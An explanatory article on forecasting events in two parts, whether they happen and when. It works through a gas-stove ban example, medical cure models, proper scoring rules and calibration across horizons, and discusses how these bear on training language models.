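# Training language models to separate confidence about whether from confidence about when

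## What is the difference between confidence that something will happen and confidence about when?

Forecasting an uncertain event means judging whether it will happen and, if so, when. A forecaster can be confident about one and unsure about the other. The difference matters to anyone who has to choose when to act, and people now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for such forecasts.

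Suppose the owner of a small restaurant asks a chatbot whether the city will ban gas stoves in commercial kitchens. The owner can convert the kitchen to electric cooking now, wait until the present stoves wear out in about five years, or plan to keep using gas permanently. The chatbot replies that a ban is very likely. That is a reason to drop the third plan, but it doesn't help the owner choose between the first two. Waiting risks a closed kitchen if the ban will probably come this year, while converting now means scrapping good stoves if it is probably seven years off. A reply about the date alone would be no more useful. Even if the chatbot says that the council will act this spring if it acts at all, there may be only a 5% chance that it acts, in which case the owner may sensibly do nothing.

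### Two forecasters with the same 90%

Two forecasters, A and B, might each give the ban (or any other event) a 90% chance of happening within ten years. This 90% is the occurrence probability, the chance that the event happens by the last date considered. A and B differ in their timing distributions, which show how each divides probability among the ten years, assuming the event happens. A puts 10% of the timing probability in year one and 15% in year two, while B puts 88% in year one and 2% in year two.

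| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence probability (within ten years) | 90% | 90% |
| Timing probability in year one | 10% | 88% |
| Timing probability in year two | 15% | 2% |
| Timing probability in years three to ten | 75% | 10% |
| Chance that the event happens by the end of year one | 9% | 79.2% |
| Chance that the event happens by the end of year two | 22.5% | 81% |

The last two rows are the occurrence probability multiplied by the timing probability up to that date. For A, 0.9 × 0.10 gives 9%, and 0.9 × 0.25 gives 22.5%.

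Both forecasters can truthfully tell the restaurant owner "I am 90% confident". The owner should call an electrician if B says it, but can probably wait a year and ask again if A does. B could also mean that the ban, if it comes at all, is 90% likely to come by the end of year two, since 90% of B's timing probability falls in the first two years.

A figure like A's 22.5% is a cumulative probability, which is the probability that an event happens by a deadline. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) sets out the general form, in which a forecast gives the probability that the event happens by any given time. The horizon is the time from the forecast to the deadline, which is two years for the 22.5%.

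For some events, only the outcome or only the timing is uncertain. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, separate scheduled events, such as next quarter's figure for economic growth, from events that can happen at any time, such as floods, wars and insolvencies. A scheduled event has a fixed date, so only its outcome is in doubt. A person's death, however, is certain over a long enough horizon, and the only uncertainty is when it will happen.

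Prediction markets show what the two answers look like side by side. On Polymarket, a market of this kind, a contract pays out if a stated event happens by a deadline, so its price is roughly the probability that traders give the event. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, look at the prices on February 21, 2026 for a US strike on Iran. A strike by February 28 stood at 0.20, a strike by March 31 at 0.63 and a strike by December 31 at 0.75. Dividing the first price by the last gives about 0.27, the chance that a strike would come by February 28 if it came at all that year. So traders thought a strike likely, and thought it unlikely within the week. Someone who saw only the December price could easily have taken it as a warning for the next few days, and someone who saw only the February price could have concluded that traders did not expect a strike. (The strike came on February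 28. The first reader would have been right about the date, on evidence that did not support it.)

Forecasts often give a probability for only one deadline. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the following thirty years. Eleven years later, a sequence of earthquakes at Ridgecrest reached magnitude 7.1, in an area where the thirty-year probability of a quake above magnitude 6.7 was below 10%. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, points out that nobody can properly check a thirty-year figure until 2038. To work out what it implied for the first eleven years, a reader has to assume, for instance, that the risk is the same every year. The reader would not need such an assumption if the Survey had given a probability for each year.

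### Two ways of merging them

A forecaster, human or machine, might run the two answers together in either direction.

Confidence about the direction of events can carry over to the date. For example, a forecaster who is sure that regulation is heading towards electric kitchens might say that the ban "is coming soon". A would be wrong to say this, because A's own chance of a ban in year one is 9%. Some carry-over is reasonable, because likelier events tend to come sooner, other things being equal. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year. If it has a 90% chance of happening within ten years, the chance that it comes in year one, given that it happens in that period, is about 23%. If it has only a 30% chance over ten years, that figure is about 12%. But it is a mistake to rely on this tendency when there is better information about the date.

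There is some evidence that people make the link too freely. Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, told 39 students about a ten-round evening of poker in which a player got a common hand (one pair) in one round and a very rare hand (four of a kind) in another. On average, the students guessed that the pair came in round 3.5 and the four of a kind in round 5.2, although a rare hand is no more likely late in the evening than early. The result is only suggestive because the sample is small. Also, a pair turns up in about 42% of hands, so a student who pictured the player's first pair of the evening was right to guess an early round.

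The confusion can also happen in reverse, when doubt about the date leads to vagueness about the event. Asked for a forecast, A thinks of the wide spread of possible years and replies that "it is hard to say" or that a ban "may or may not happen". The owner takes this to mean roughly even odds, although A puts the chance of a ban at 90%, and signs a long lease on new gas equipment. The reply isn't false, but it expresses doubt about whether a ban will happen, when A is mostly unsure about when. Wakslak's experiments do not test for this reverse confusion.

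How often people or models make either error is an empirical question, and the two kinds of confidence may not be hard to keep apart. *Two sources of uncertainty independently modulate temporal expectancy* (Grabenhorst, Maloney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commuter who wonders when a train will arrive while knowing that it may have been cancelled. In the paper's experiment, 24 people pressed a button as fast as they could at a signal. Both the chance that the signal would come at all (100%, 80% or 60%) and the pattern of times at which it came were varied. People responded more slowly on average when the signal was less certain, and the effect was much the same whatever the pattern of times, which suggests that they tracked the two uncertainties separately. However, these reactions took place within a second or two, and people who separate the uncertainties on that timescale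 may still confuse them in a sentence about the next decade.

### Calibration and sharpness

One way researchers judge probabilities against events is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard example, which Lehmann takes from the statistician Philip Dawid, a forecaster is well calibrated if events he gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy. LessWrong's *Calibration*, a reference page on a community site about reasoning, compares a person who picks the right one of two options 60% of the time and is 60% confident with a person who is right 90% of the time and 99% confident. The second person is more accurate but less well calibrated.

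A forecaster can be well calibrated at one horizon and poorly calibrated at another. Suppose A and B each repeat their forecasts for many similar events, and 90% of the events happen within ten years. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated at ten years, but they cannot both be perfectly calibrated at one year, because A expects about 9% of the events by then and B expects about 79%.

Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. B's timing distribution is sharp, with 88% in a single year, while A spreads 75% over the last eight years. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) stresses that sharpness is a property of the forecast alone, so anyone can measure it before the outcome is known, whereas calibration depends on what happens. Its rule is "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance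 of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but of little help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. B's sharpness is a fault if the events mostly arrive in year six, because B puts most of its probability on a different year.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. The best known comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by choosing forecasts to suit the scoring method instead of stating what they believed. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

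Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures. His example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than 0.42, by saying 30% every time.

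The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, a 90% forecast scores about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. The log score penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a log score of minus infinity.

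Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For someone who believes an event has a 90% chance, reporting 90% gives an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Reporting 100% gives 0.10, and reporting 50% gives 0.25. A rule can seem sensible and still fail this test. If the reward were the probability given to what happened, reporting 90% would score 0.82 on average and reporting 100% would score 0.90, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

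Even a proper scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts when the date of an event is uncertain. If forecasters are paid as soon as the event happens, someone who correctly predicts year one is paid that year, while someone who wrongly predicts it may not be penalized for a decade. Hoga and Lehmann prove that a forecaster who prefers earlier payment does best under this arrangement by overstating the chance of an early date, and they find signs of this in data from a forecasting tournament. The resulting forecasts look overconfident about when the event will happen, although the forecasters may privately think an early date is less likely than they report.

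The choice of question matters as much as the choice of scoring rule. If the ban comes in year seven, A and B both get a Brier score of 0.01 on the question "within ten years?". On the question "within one year?", A's forecast of 9% scores 0.008 and B's forecast of 79.2% scores 0.63.

### Language models and rewards

Scores like these can also be used to train a language model. The model first learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, the standard objective that *RLP* (2025) describes. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to give answers like the better-rewarded ones more often.

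The reward can come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes, or from a rule that compares the answer with a reference, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes as the more recent approach. People who rate a forecast today do not know how it will turn out, so they can only reward how convincing it seems. A rule can apply a proper score once the outcome is known. But if the rule scores only the question "within ten years?", a model that reports A's forecast and a model that reports B's get the same reward whatever happens, so training does not favour the better set of dates.

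## How can one forecast be split into a whether part and a when part?

A forecast that gives a probability for every deadline up to some last date, D, is the product of two parts, as it was for A and B. With π for the occurrence probability, G(d) for the timing distribution up to a deadline d, and F(d) for the cumulative probability, the rule is

F(d) = π × G(d)

The formula needs no assumption about the event, because anything that happens by an early deadline also happens by the last date. The chance that the event happens by the early deadline is therefore the chance that it happens by the last date, multiplied by the chance that it comes early if it happens. Dividing F(d) by π gives G(d), as with the prices for a strike on Iran. G reaches 1 at the last date even if the event is unlikely, because it covers only the cases in which the event happens. Fan and colleagues also split the log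 score of such forecasts into a whether part and a when part.

A's cumulative probability of a ban, F, is 0.09 at one year, 0.225 at two years and 0.90 at ten. B's is 0.792, 0.81 and 0.90 at the same dates. The whether part and the when part can each change without the other. If A came to think a ban half as likely but kept the same view of its timing, all three of A's probabilities would halve. If A only came to expect the ban sooner, the one-year and two-year probabilities would rise and the ten-year probability would stay at 0.90.

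### The survival function and the hazard

A survival function or a hazard can also describe the same forecast. The survival function, S(d) = 1 − F(d), is the chance that the event has not happened by d. The hazard is the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet.

With one-year periods, A's hazard in year one is 9%. A's probability of a ban in year two is 13.5%, but the year-two hazard assumes that year one passes without a ban, which has a 91% chance. A's hazard in year two is therefore 0.135 / 0.91, or about 14.8%. The same calculation for B gives 79.2% in year one and 0.018 / 0.208, or about 8.7%, in year two. So if year one passes without a ban, B gives a lower probability than A of a ban in the following year.

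The simplest assumption about timing is that the hazard never changes. If it is h every year, getting through d years without the event means escaping d times, so S(d) = (1 − h)^d. One probability then fixes all the others. A 90% chance within ten years means S(10) = 0.10, which requires a hazard of about 20.6% a year. In general, a probability π for a last date D years away implies

F(d) = 1 − (1 − π)^(d/D)

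If the risk is the same every year, the 90% forecast implies a probability of 36.9% within two years, 68.4% within five and 99% within twenty. The same assumption gives the figure missing from the California earthquake forecast, since a thirty-year probability below 10% implies one below about 3.8% for the first eleven years.

| | A | B | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban after one year | 91% | 20.8% | 79.4% |
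| No ban after two years | 77.5% | 19% | 63.1% |
| No ban after ten years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hazard in year one | 9% | 79.2% | 20.6% |
| Hazard in year two | 14.8% | 8.7% | 20.6% |

A constant hazard suits events that have no schedule and no build-up. It misrepresents the views of both A, who thinks a ban needs time, and B, who thinks one is imminent. A compromise is to divide time into intervals, hold the hazard constant within each, and let it differ between them. *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (Kızılaslan and Vitelli, 2025) does this for cancer data. A forecaster can then state probabilities for a few deadlines, and a reader can estimate the probability for any date in between.

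### Cure models in medicine

Medical statisticians developed the split to study cancer treatment. Standard survival models assume that every patient will eventually have the event under study, such as a relapse, but successful treatment means that some patients never will. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, trace the alternative to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. Their mixture cure model treats patients as a mixture of two groups, the cured, who will never relapse, and the uncured, who will. The share of all patients still free of relapse at time t is

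S(t) = (1 − π) + π × S_u(t)

where π is the uncured share and S_u(t) is the fraction of uncured patients who have not relapsed yet. (Some papers use π for the cured share instead.) Since S_u is 1 − G, this is the same equation as before. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, write it directly as a probability times a distribution of event times. The difference is that cure models have no last date, so π is the chance that a patient ever relapses.

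Researchers call the whether part "incidence" and the when part "latency". Farewell (1982) modelled incidence with logistic regression, which relates a probability to characteristics such as age or treatment. For latency, researchers often use a Cox model, in which each characteristic multiplies the hazard by a factor that stays constant over time. Each part can have its own causes, so a drug may cure more patients without delaying relapse in the others, or delay relapse without curing anyone. The same reasoning applies outside medicine, since some couples never conceive and most borrowers never default. Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom (2020), in *A presmoothing approach for estimation in semiparametric mixture cure models*, mention the time until conception and the time until default as examples, along with the time until a laid-off worker finds a job.

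In one melanoma trial, interferon seemed to change whether patients relapsed but not when. The Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group compared high-dose interferon after surgery with close observation. Lázaro, Armero and Gómez-Rubio (2018), in *Approximate Bayesian inference for mixture cure models*, reanalysed the data on 284 patients. They estimate that interferon raised the share who never relapse from about 24% to 36% among men of average age, and from about 26% to 38% among women. Among patients who did relapse, the estimated hazard was about 10% lower with interferon, but the 95% interval ran from 34% lower to 22% higher, so the trial gives no clear sign that interferon delayed their relapse.

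A treatment that only cures more people also raises the median time without relapse, because it takes longer for half of a group to relapse when fewer of its members ever will. The median was 1.82 years with interferon and 0.98 years without it, so someone who ignored the split could easily have concluded that interferon delayed relapse.

Lázaro and colleagues find the reverse pattern for deaths among 91 leukaemia patients who received bone marrow, either from a matched donor or from their own body. The estimated share of long-term survivors was 29% with donor marrow and 21% with the patient's own, but the intervals overlapped widely. Among the patients who died, those who received their own marrow had about twice the hazard, a clear difference. The type of graft changed when patients died, but it is unclear whether it changed their chance of long-term survival.

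### "Never" and "not yet"

These estimates depend on telling cured patients from patients who have not relapsed yet, which is difficult. If a patient has not relapsed by the end of a study, her record is censored, meaning that the date of any later relapse is unknown. A cured patient and a patient who will relapse the following year therefore have the same record. *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* points out that trials with limited follow-up often count both as cured.

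Suppose a researcher watches many cities for two years and finds that 22.5% of them ban gas stoves. A's forecast fits this exactly, because it gives an occurrence probability of 90% and puts a quarter of the bans in the first two years. But an occurrence probability of 45% fits equally well if half of the bans come in the first two years, and so does 22.5% if all of them do. The exact dates of the early bans can't distinguish these three explanations, because all three can match them. Two years of data therefore determine the product of π and G for those two years, but not π or G separately.

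Researchers therefore plot the estimated share of patients still free of relapse and look for a plateau. If the curve falls and then stays flat for a long time, with many patients still under observation, they take its level as the cured share. According to Yuen and Musta, this estimate becomes accurate as the number of patients grows, provided observation lasts longer than the slowest possible relapse takes. If observation stops earlier, the estimate of π is too low, so too many patients appear to be cured.

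A false plateau can pass formal tests. Putter and Andersen simulated two groups of 2,500 people in which everyone eventually has the event, so the true cured share was zero, but the hazard rises and falls like a wave. They ended observation after two to three units of time, when the hazard was close to zero. The curves had flattened, formal tests indicated both a plateau and sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated the cured share at 56% in one group and 54% in the other. When they extended observation to between six and seven units, the data passed the tests again and the estimated cured share was about 25%.

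The wave may be fairly realistic for the events that people ask forecasters about, although Putter and Andersen admit that it looks contrived. A council that revises its building code every few years would produce much the same pattern, and the years between revisions could look like a permanent decision not to act on gas.

Yuen and Musta propose a looser standard, in which follow-up is long enough if no more than, say, 1% of the uncured would have the event after the study ends. Their test still relies on outside knowledge. It assumes that events become steadily rarer towards the end of the study and afterwards, which is false for the simulated wave, and it requires the researcher to name a time after which the event is almost impossible. Doctors sometimes know enough to do that. *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative from Life-Prolonging Effects* (Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues,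 2024) reports that for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects children and young adults, doctors consider more than 95% of patients who go five years without a relapse to be cured. New kinds of law or technology rarely have an equivalent rule, because nobody has watched enough cases for long enough.

A wrong model of when can distort the estimate of whether, even with long follow-up. Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom (2022), in *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models*, simulated data that violated the Cox model's assumption of constant hazard ratios, with some people observed past the last possible event time. They fitted the usual model anyway. With 400 people, it overstated every coefficient in the whether part by between 24% and 31%. The errors were only slightly larger with 200 people, so more data would not have helped much.

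When Musta and colleagues also reanalyzed the melanoma trial with the standard method, interferon's effect on cure was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). It became significant (p = 0.03) when they removed age and treatment from the timing part of the model, leaving only sex. Their own method, which depends less on the timing model, found a significant effect both times. All the estimates point in the same direction, so interferon probably cured some patients, but the rise from 24% to 36% is less certain than it looks. *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy*, which reports a trial with fifteen years of follow-up, also gives different cure rates depending on the model, with 48% under one type and a lower rate under a mixture cure model.

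Putter and Andersen give a more extreme example, in which two models fit the same data exactly but label different shares of patients as cured. In both models, half of the patients in a comparison group are cured. In the other group, the cured share is two-thirds under the first model and one-third under the second, so this group appears to do better than the comparison group under the first model and worse under the second. But the second model's hazard fades so quickly that half of the "uncured" patients in this group never relapse either. Adding them to the cured third gives two-thirds, the same as in the first model. The two models predict the same number of relapses by any date, and differ only in which of the other patients they label as cured.

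### Why a forecast needs a last date

Stating a last date removes the need for such labels. The occurrence probability becomes the chance that the event happens by, say, the end of 2036, and in 2037 anyone can check whether it did. A forecast that something will "ever" happen has no such date, so if the event has not happened by 2037, the forecaster can still say that it will.

Asking whether an event will ever happen also makes the occurrence probability less informative. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, an event has a 63% chance of happening within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. Putter and Andersen similarly object to cure models of death because everyone eventually dies. In the bone marrow study, where death was the event, the "cured" can only be people who would live well beyond the end of the study.

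When an event never happens, it is often because something else happened first. In *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, Sanyal (2026) reviews 26 methods for this situation and finds that "cured" can mean immune to every event under study or to only one. The distinction matters for the 1,406 leukaemia patients whom Putter and Andersen examine. After a bone marrow transplant, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model that treated these deaths as ordinary censoring gave patients over 30 a slightly higher estimated chance of being cured than younger patients (87% against 84%, not a significant difference). A separate analysis of the deaths showed that the older patients died in remission at about twice the rate of the younger ones.

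A city may never ban gas stoves because the state forbids such bans first. If the forecast has a last date, that city counts as one where the ban did not happen. A researcher who dropped the city from the data, as if observation had stopped early, would overestimate how often bans happen.

A forecast has to include its last date, because changing that date changes both parts. With the same beliefs but a last date two years away instead of ten, A's occurrence probability would be 22.5%, and 40% of A's timing probability would fall in year one. B's figures would be 81% and about 98%. The last date should also be late enough to cover the decision at hand, since a ban in year eleven counts as no ban in a ten-year forecast. A last date makes a forecast checkable, but someone with two years of data still has to make assumptions about years three to ten to produce a ten-year forecast.

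### When time passes and nothing happens

Once the first part of the period has gone by without the event, the forecaster should revise the occurrence probability. Suppose that t years have passed with no ban, and write G for the timing probability up to t. The ban had a chance of πG of coming in those years, and that possibility is now gone. The chance that remains for a ban before the last date is π − πG, or π(1 − G). The chance that remains for all outcomes together is 1 − πG. Dividing one by the other gives

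updated π = π(1 − G) / (1 − πG)

A and B both started at 0.90. After two years without a ban, A's probability is 0.90 × 0.75 / 0.775, or about 0.87, and B's is 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.47. A constant hazard would give about 0.84.

The reason is easier to see in odds, where a 90% chance is 9 to 1 in favour. The update multiplies those odds by 1 − G, the share of timing probability that is still to come. A has 75% of it left, so A's odds fall from 9 to 6.75. B has 10% left, so B's odds fall to 0.9. B had said that a ban would almost certainly come in the first two years if it came at all, so two years without one is strong evidence that it isn't coming. A expected most bans to take longer, so A learns little from the wait. A forecaster who had put all of the timing probability in the first two years would drop to zero, and one who had put none of it there would not change their forecast.

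The formula accounts only for the passage of time. B's original timing distribution already allowed for delay by putting 10% on years three to ten. Staying at 90% and pushing the dates back further is reasonable only if B has learned something else, for example that the council has postponed its vote. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli, 2025) includes such additional information by using measurements taken since treatment to revise a patient's outlook.

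Statisticians also use the update to fit cure models. They guess π and G, then use the formula to calculate the probability that each patient who has not relapsed is uncured. They re-estimate π and G with those probabilities as weights, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. A patient who has gone five years without a relapse gets a high probability of being cured if relapses usually come within two years, and a much lower one if they often take ten. This is one way a mistaken timing model affects the estimate of how many patients are cured.

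The updated probability refers to the original last date. After two years, A's 0.87 is the chance of a ban in the eight years that remain. A forecaster who says "90% within ten years" every January moves the last date each time, but the forecasts can still be consistent. If the hazard is constant at 20.6% a year, the chance of a ban in the next ten years is still 90% after two years without one, even though the chance of a ban by the original date has fallen to 84%.

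## How is the calibration of timing measured?

Suppose the ban on gas stoves comes in year two. A and B both gave it a 90% chance within ten years, but A had put 15% of the timing probability in year two and B had put only 2% there. We can split the log score into one number for whether the ban happens, on which A and B tie, and another for when, on which A does better.

### Splitting the log score

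Divide the time up to the last date into intervals, here years. The forecast gives the interval from d₁ to d₂ a probability of

π × (G(d₂) − G(d₁))

and gives "no event" a probability of 1 − π. The log score is the logarithm of whichever of these probabilities belongs to what happened. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if the event happens in that interval,

log score = log π + log(G(d₂) − G(d₁))

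The first term, W, scores the forecast of whether the event happens, and the second, T, scores the forecast of when. If the event does not happen, W is log(1 − π) and T is zero, because there is no event time to test the timing distribution against. Fan and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, so scores are in bits, and one bit corresponds to a factor of two in probability.

For the ban in year two, W is log₂ 0.9, or −0.15 bits, for both forecasters. T is log₂ 0.15, or −2.74 bits, for A and log₂ 0.02, or −5.64 bits, for B. Their scores differ by 2.9 bits, all from timing, because A gave year two 7.5 times as much probability as B did.

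Each term is itself a proper score. W is the ordinary log score for a yes-or-no question, and T is the ordinary log score for the date, counted only when the event happens. A forecaster therefore can't improve the expected W by distorting the dates, or the expected T by distorting the occurrence probability.

The raw size of T means little because it depends on the width of the intervals. With months instead of years, each interval would hold less probability and everyone's T would fall. Fan and colleagues therefore compare T with that of a reference forecast that has the same π but spreads it over time by assuming a constant daily chance of the event. For W, their reference is how often events with similarly distant deadlines happen. If a ban comes in year two, the constant-chance forecast has a T of −2.46, so A does 0.28 bits worse than the reference and B does 3.18 bits worse. If the ban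 had come in year one, B would have done 1.95 bits better than the reference and A 1.19 bits worse. Because the results depend so much on when a single ban happens, the forecasters' skill can be judged only from averages over many events.

Those averages need more questions to stabilize for T than for W. If 200 questions produce 20 events, all 200 test the occurrence probabilities but only 20 test the timing forecasts. A single forecast of zero can also ruin an average, so Fan and colleagues raise every probability to at least 0.005.

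### Scoring every deadline

A simpler method is to check one deadline at a time. A researcher groups all the one-year forecasts by stated probability, then plots each group's probability against the share of its events that happened within the year. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Hoga and Lehmann draw one for Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast for points. Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled ones happened, but only 17.1% of the unscheduled ones did.

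A reliability diagram doesn't measure sharpness, but the Brier score for the same deadline rewards it. Neither shows which part of a forecast is wrong. If fewer events happen within a year than forecast, the forecaster may have overestimated the chance that they would happen at all, or expected them too soon.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers all deadlines at once. It takes the squared difference between the cumulative probability and the outcome at each date (0 before the event, 1 afterwards) and adds these up over time. For a deadline ladder, which is one question repeated with several deadlines, the equivalent is the sum of the Brier scores. The integrated Brier score averages over time instead of summing. *Let the Experts Speak* (2025), for example, averages the Brier score over a set of dates. The choice of dates matters, because a ladder with five deadlines in the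 first year and one in the tenth mostly tests forecasts for the first year.

The table below gives scores for A and B at ten yearly deadlines, assuming each spreads the remaining timing probability evenly over years three to ten. Higher log scores and lower Brier scores are better.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in year two: log score (bits) | −2.89 | −5.80 |
| Ban in year two: sum of Brier scores | 2.16 | 0.82 |
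| No ban in ten years: log score (bits) | −3.32 | −3.32 |
| No ban in ten years: sum of Brier scores | 3.28 | 7.21 |

If the ban comes in year two, B does better on the CRPS and A does better on the log score. The CRPS penalizes B heavily at only one deadline, because B expected the ban in year one. It penalizes A a little at years three, four and five, because A still doubted that the ban would have come by then. The log score depends only on the probability given to the year in which the ban came, so B gets no credit for being close. The CRPS is probably the better guide for a restaurant owner, who would lose little by converting the kitchen a year early.

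The last two rows show that squared error does not split as the log score does. A and B both gave 10% to "no ban", so their log scores are equal. But B's Brier penalties are more than twice A's, so the timing distribution affects the result even though there was no date to predict.

The two parts also interact when the ban does come. If it comes in year seven, A's two-year forecast of 22.5% has a squared error of 0.051. If A halved the occurrence probability and kept its timing the same, that error would fall to 0.013. A forecaster who expects events too early can therefore score better at the early deadlines by lowering the probability that they happen at all.

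### Ranking and D-calibration

The concordance index measures only whether a forecaster puts cases in the right order. It is the fraction of pairs in which the case with the higher predicted risk has the event first. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If three cities ban gas stoves after ten, twenty and thirty years, a forecaster who predicted one, two and three months gets a perfect score. *Let the Experts Speak* calculates the index from only the median of each patient's predicted survival distribution.

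Versions of concordance that use the whole predicted curve can score false forecasts above true ones. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, constructed two groups with known distributions of event times and drew a sample of 1,000. The true distributions had a concordance of 0.541, while a false set of curves, which ranked the groups by their momentary hazard, scored 0.749. The log score correctly ranked the true distributions higher, at −1.38 against −11.03 for the false ones.

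D-calibration tests the timing forecasts against the actual dates. For each event, a researcher finds how much of the predicted distribution lies before the actual date. A ban at the end of year two falls at the 25% mark of A's timing distribution and the 90% mark of B's. If the forecasts are calibrated, then over many events a tenth of these marks fall in each tenth of the range from 0% to 100%. If the marks cluster near zero, events come sooner than forecast. If they cluster at both ends, the forecasts are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the forecasts are too wide.

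A forecaster can pass the D-calibration test without knowing anything about individual cases, by giving every city the same distribution, as long as it matches the overall pattern. Passing therefore doesn't imply a good concordance index, which measures ranking, or vice versa. A small average error in the predicted date guarantees neither good ranking nor D-calibration. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026), a language model did well on date error for one group of prostate cancer patients but ranked them worse than a specialized model and failed D-calibration.

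### Errors that cancel across horizons

Pooling forecasts with different deadlines can hide large errors. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 200 events, 100 with a deadline in one month and 100 with a deadline in five years.

| Deadline | Stated probability | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 80% | 65 of 100 |
| Five years | 80% | 95 of 100 |
| Both together | 80% | 160 of 200 |

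The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over all 200 forecasts, but it is overconfident by 15 points at one month and underconfident by 15 points at five years. Someone who relied on the one-month forecasts would expect to be wrong a fifth of the time but would be wrong more than a third of the time.

This kind of cancelling is common in forecasts of quantities such as traffic speed and air pollution. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 datasets and compared the pooled calibration error with the average of the errors at each horizon. The average was larger for 98% of the model-dataset pairs, and 40% larger overall.

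Researchers often correct calibration afterwards with a rule such as "replace every 80% with 75%". No single rule can fix errors that differ by horizon. In the example, replacing 80% with 65% would correct the monthly forecasts but double the error of the five-year ones. The same paper proves that, after any such correction, the average of the errors at each horizon is still at least half the original gap between the average and pooled errors. In its experiments, a standard correction cut the pooled error by 37% but the average error by only 19%.

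A separate correction for each horizon avoids this limit, but it needs enough outcomes at every horizon. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts of 80%, the share that come true will often be 9 points off by chance. Some gap between horizons will therefore appear even without a real difference, so a researcher has to test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

A model can also be calibrated about a quantity on each date but miscalibrated about when it will cross a threshold. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach et al., 2025) proves that separate forecasts for each date don't determine the chance of a crossing. Suppose unemployment has a 10% chance of being above 6% in May and a 10% chance in June. The chance that it is above 6% in at least one of those months could be 10%, if the two always happen together, or 20%, if they never do. To forecast the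 date of the first crossing, a model has to forecast the quantity's whole path over time or the date itself.

### Cases that are still open

Researchers often want to score a forecast before its last date. If two years have passed without a ban, the case is censored, like that of a patient who has not relapsed by the end of a study. The forecast gave "no ban by time t" a probability of 1 − πG(t), so the case contributes

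log(1 − πG(t))

to the log score. For A this is log₂ 0.775, or −0.37 bits, and for B it is log₂ 0.19, or −2.40 bits.

This term combines the whether and when parts of the forecast again, because the logarithm of a difference does not separate into a sum. An open case can show that a forecast assigned too much probability to the event happening early, but it can't show whether the error was in the probability that the event happens at all or in its timing.

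The interim score is, however, the first part of the final score. After two years without a ban, A's updated probability is 87% and B's is 47%. If the remaining eight years also pass without a ban, A loses another 2.95 bits and B another 0.93, which brings both scores to the −3.32 in the table.

Scoring only the questions that have resolved introduces a bias, because a question can resolve "yes" on any day but can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 40% chance to each of 100 events that may happen by the end of December, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 20 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", so scoring only those questions compares the forecaster's 40% with an observed frequency of 100%.

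Hoga and Lehmann call this the surprisingly-early bias. They removed it from the Metaculus data by dropping 35 events and keeping only those whose outcome had to be known by the time they collected the data. They also warn against grouping forecasts by how long the event took. The group that took less than a year contains too many events that came sooner than expected, so even a perfect forecaster looks miscalibrated.

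The bias affects scores for timing too. Suppose that A's forecast is exactly right for many cities. After two years, 22.5% of them have banned gas stoves, 9% in year one and 13.5% in year two. On those bans alone, A's average T is −2.97 bits, while a forecaster who assumed a constant hazard gets −2.33 and appears to know more about timing. When the other 77.5% of cities are included as open cases, the correct forecast scores higher, with an average log score of −0.99 for A and −1.07 for the constant hazard.

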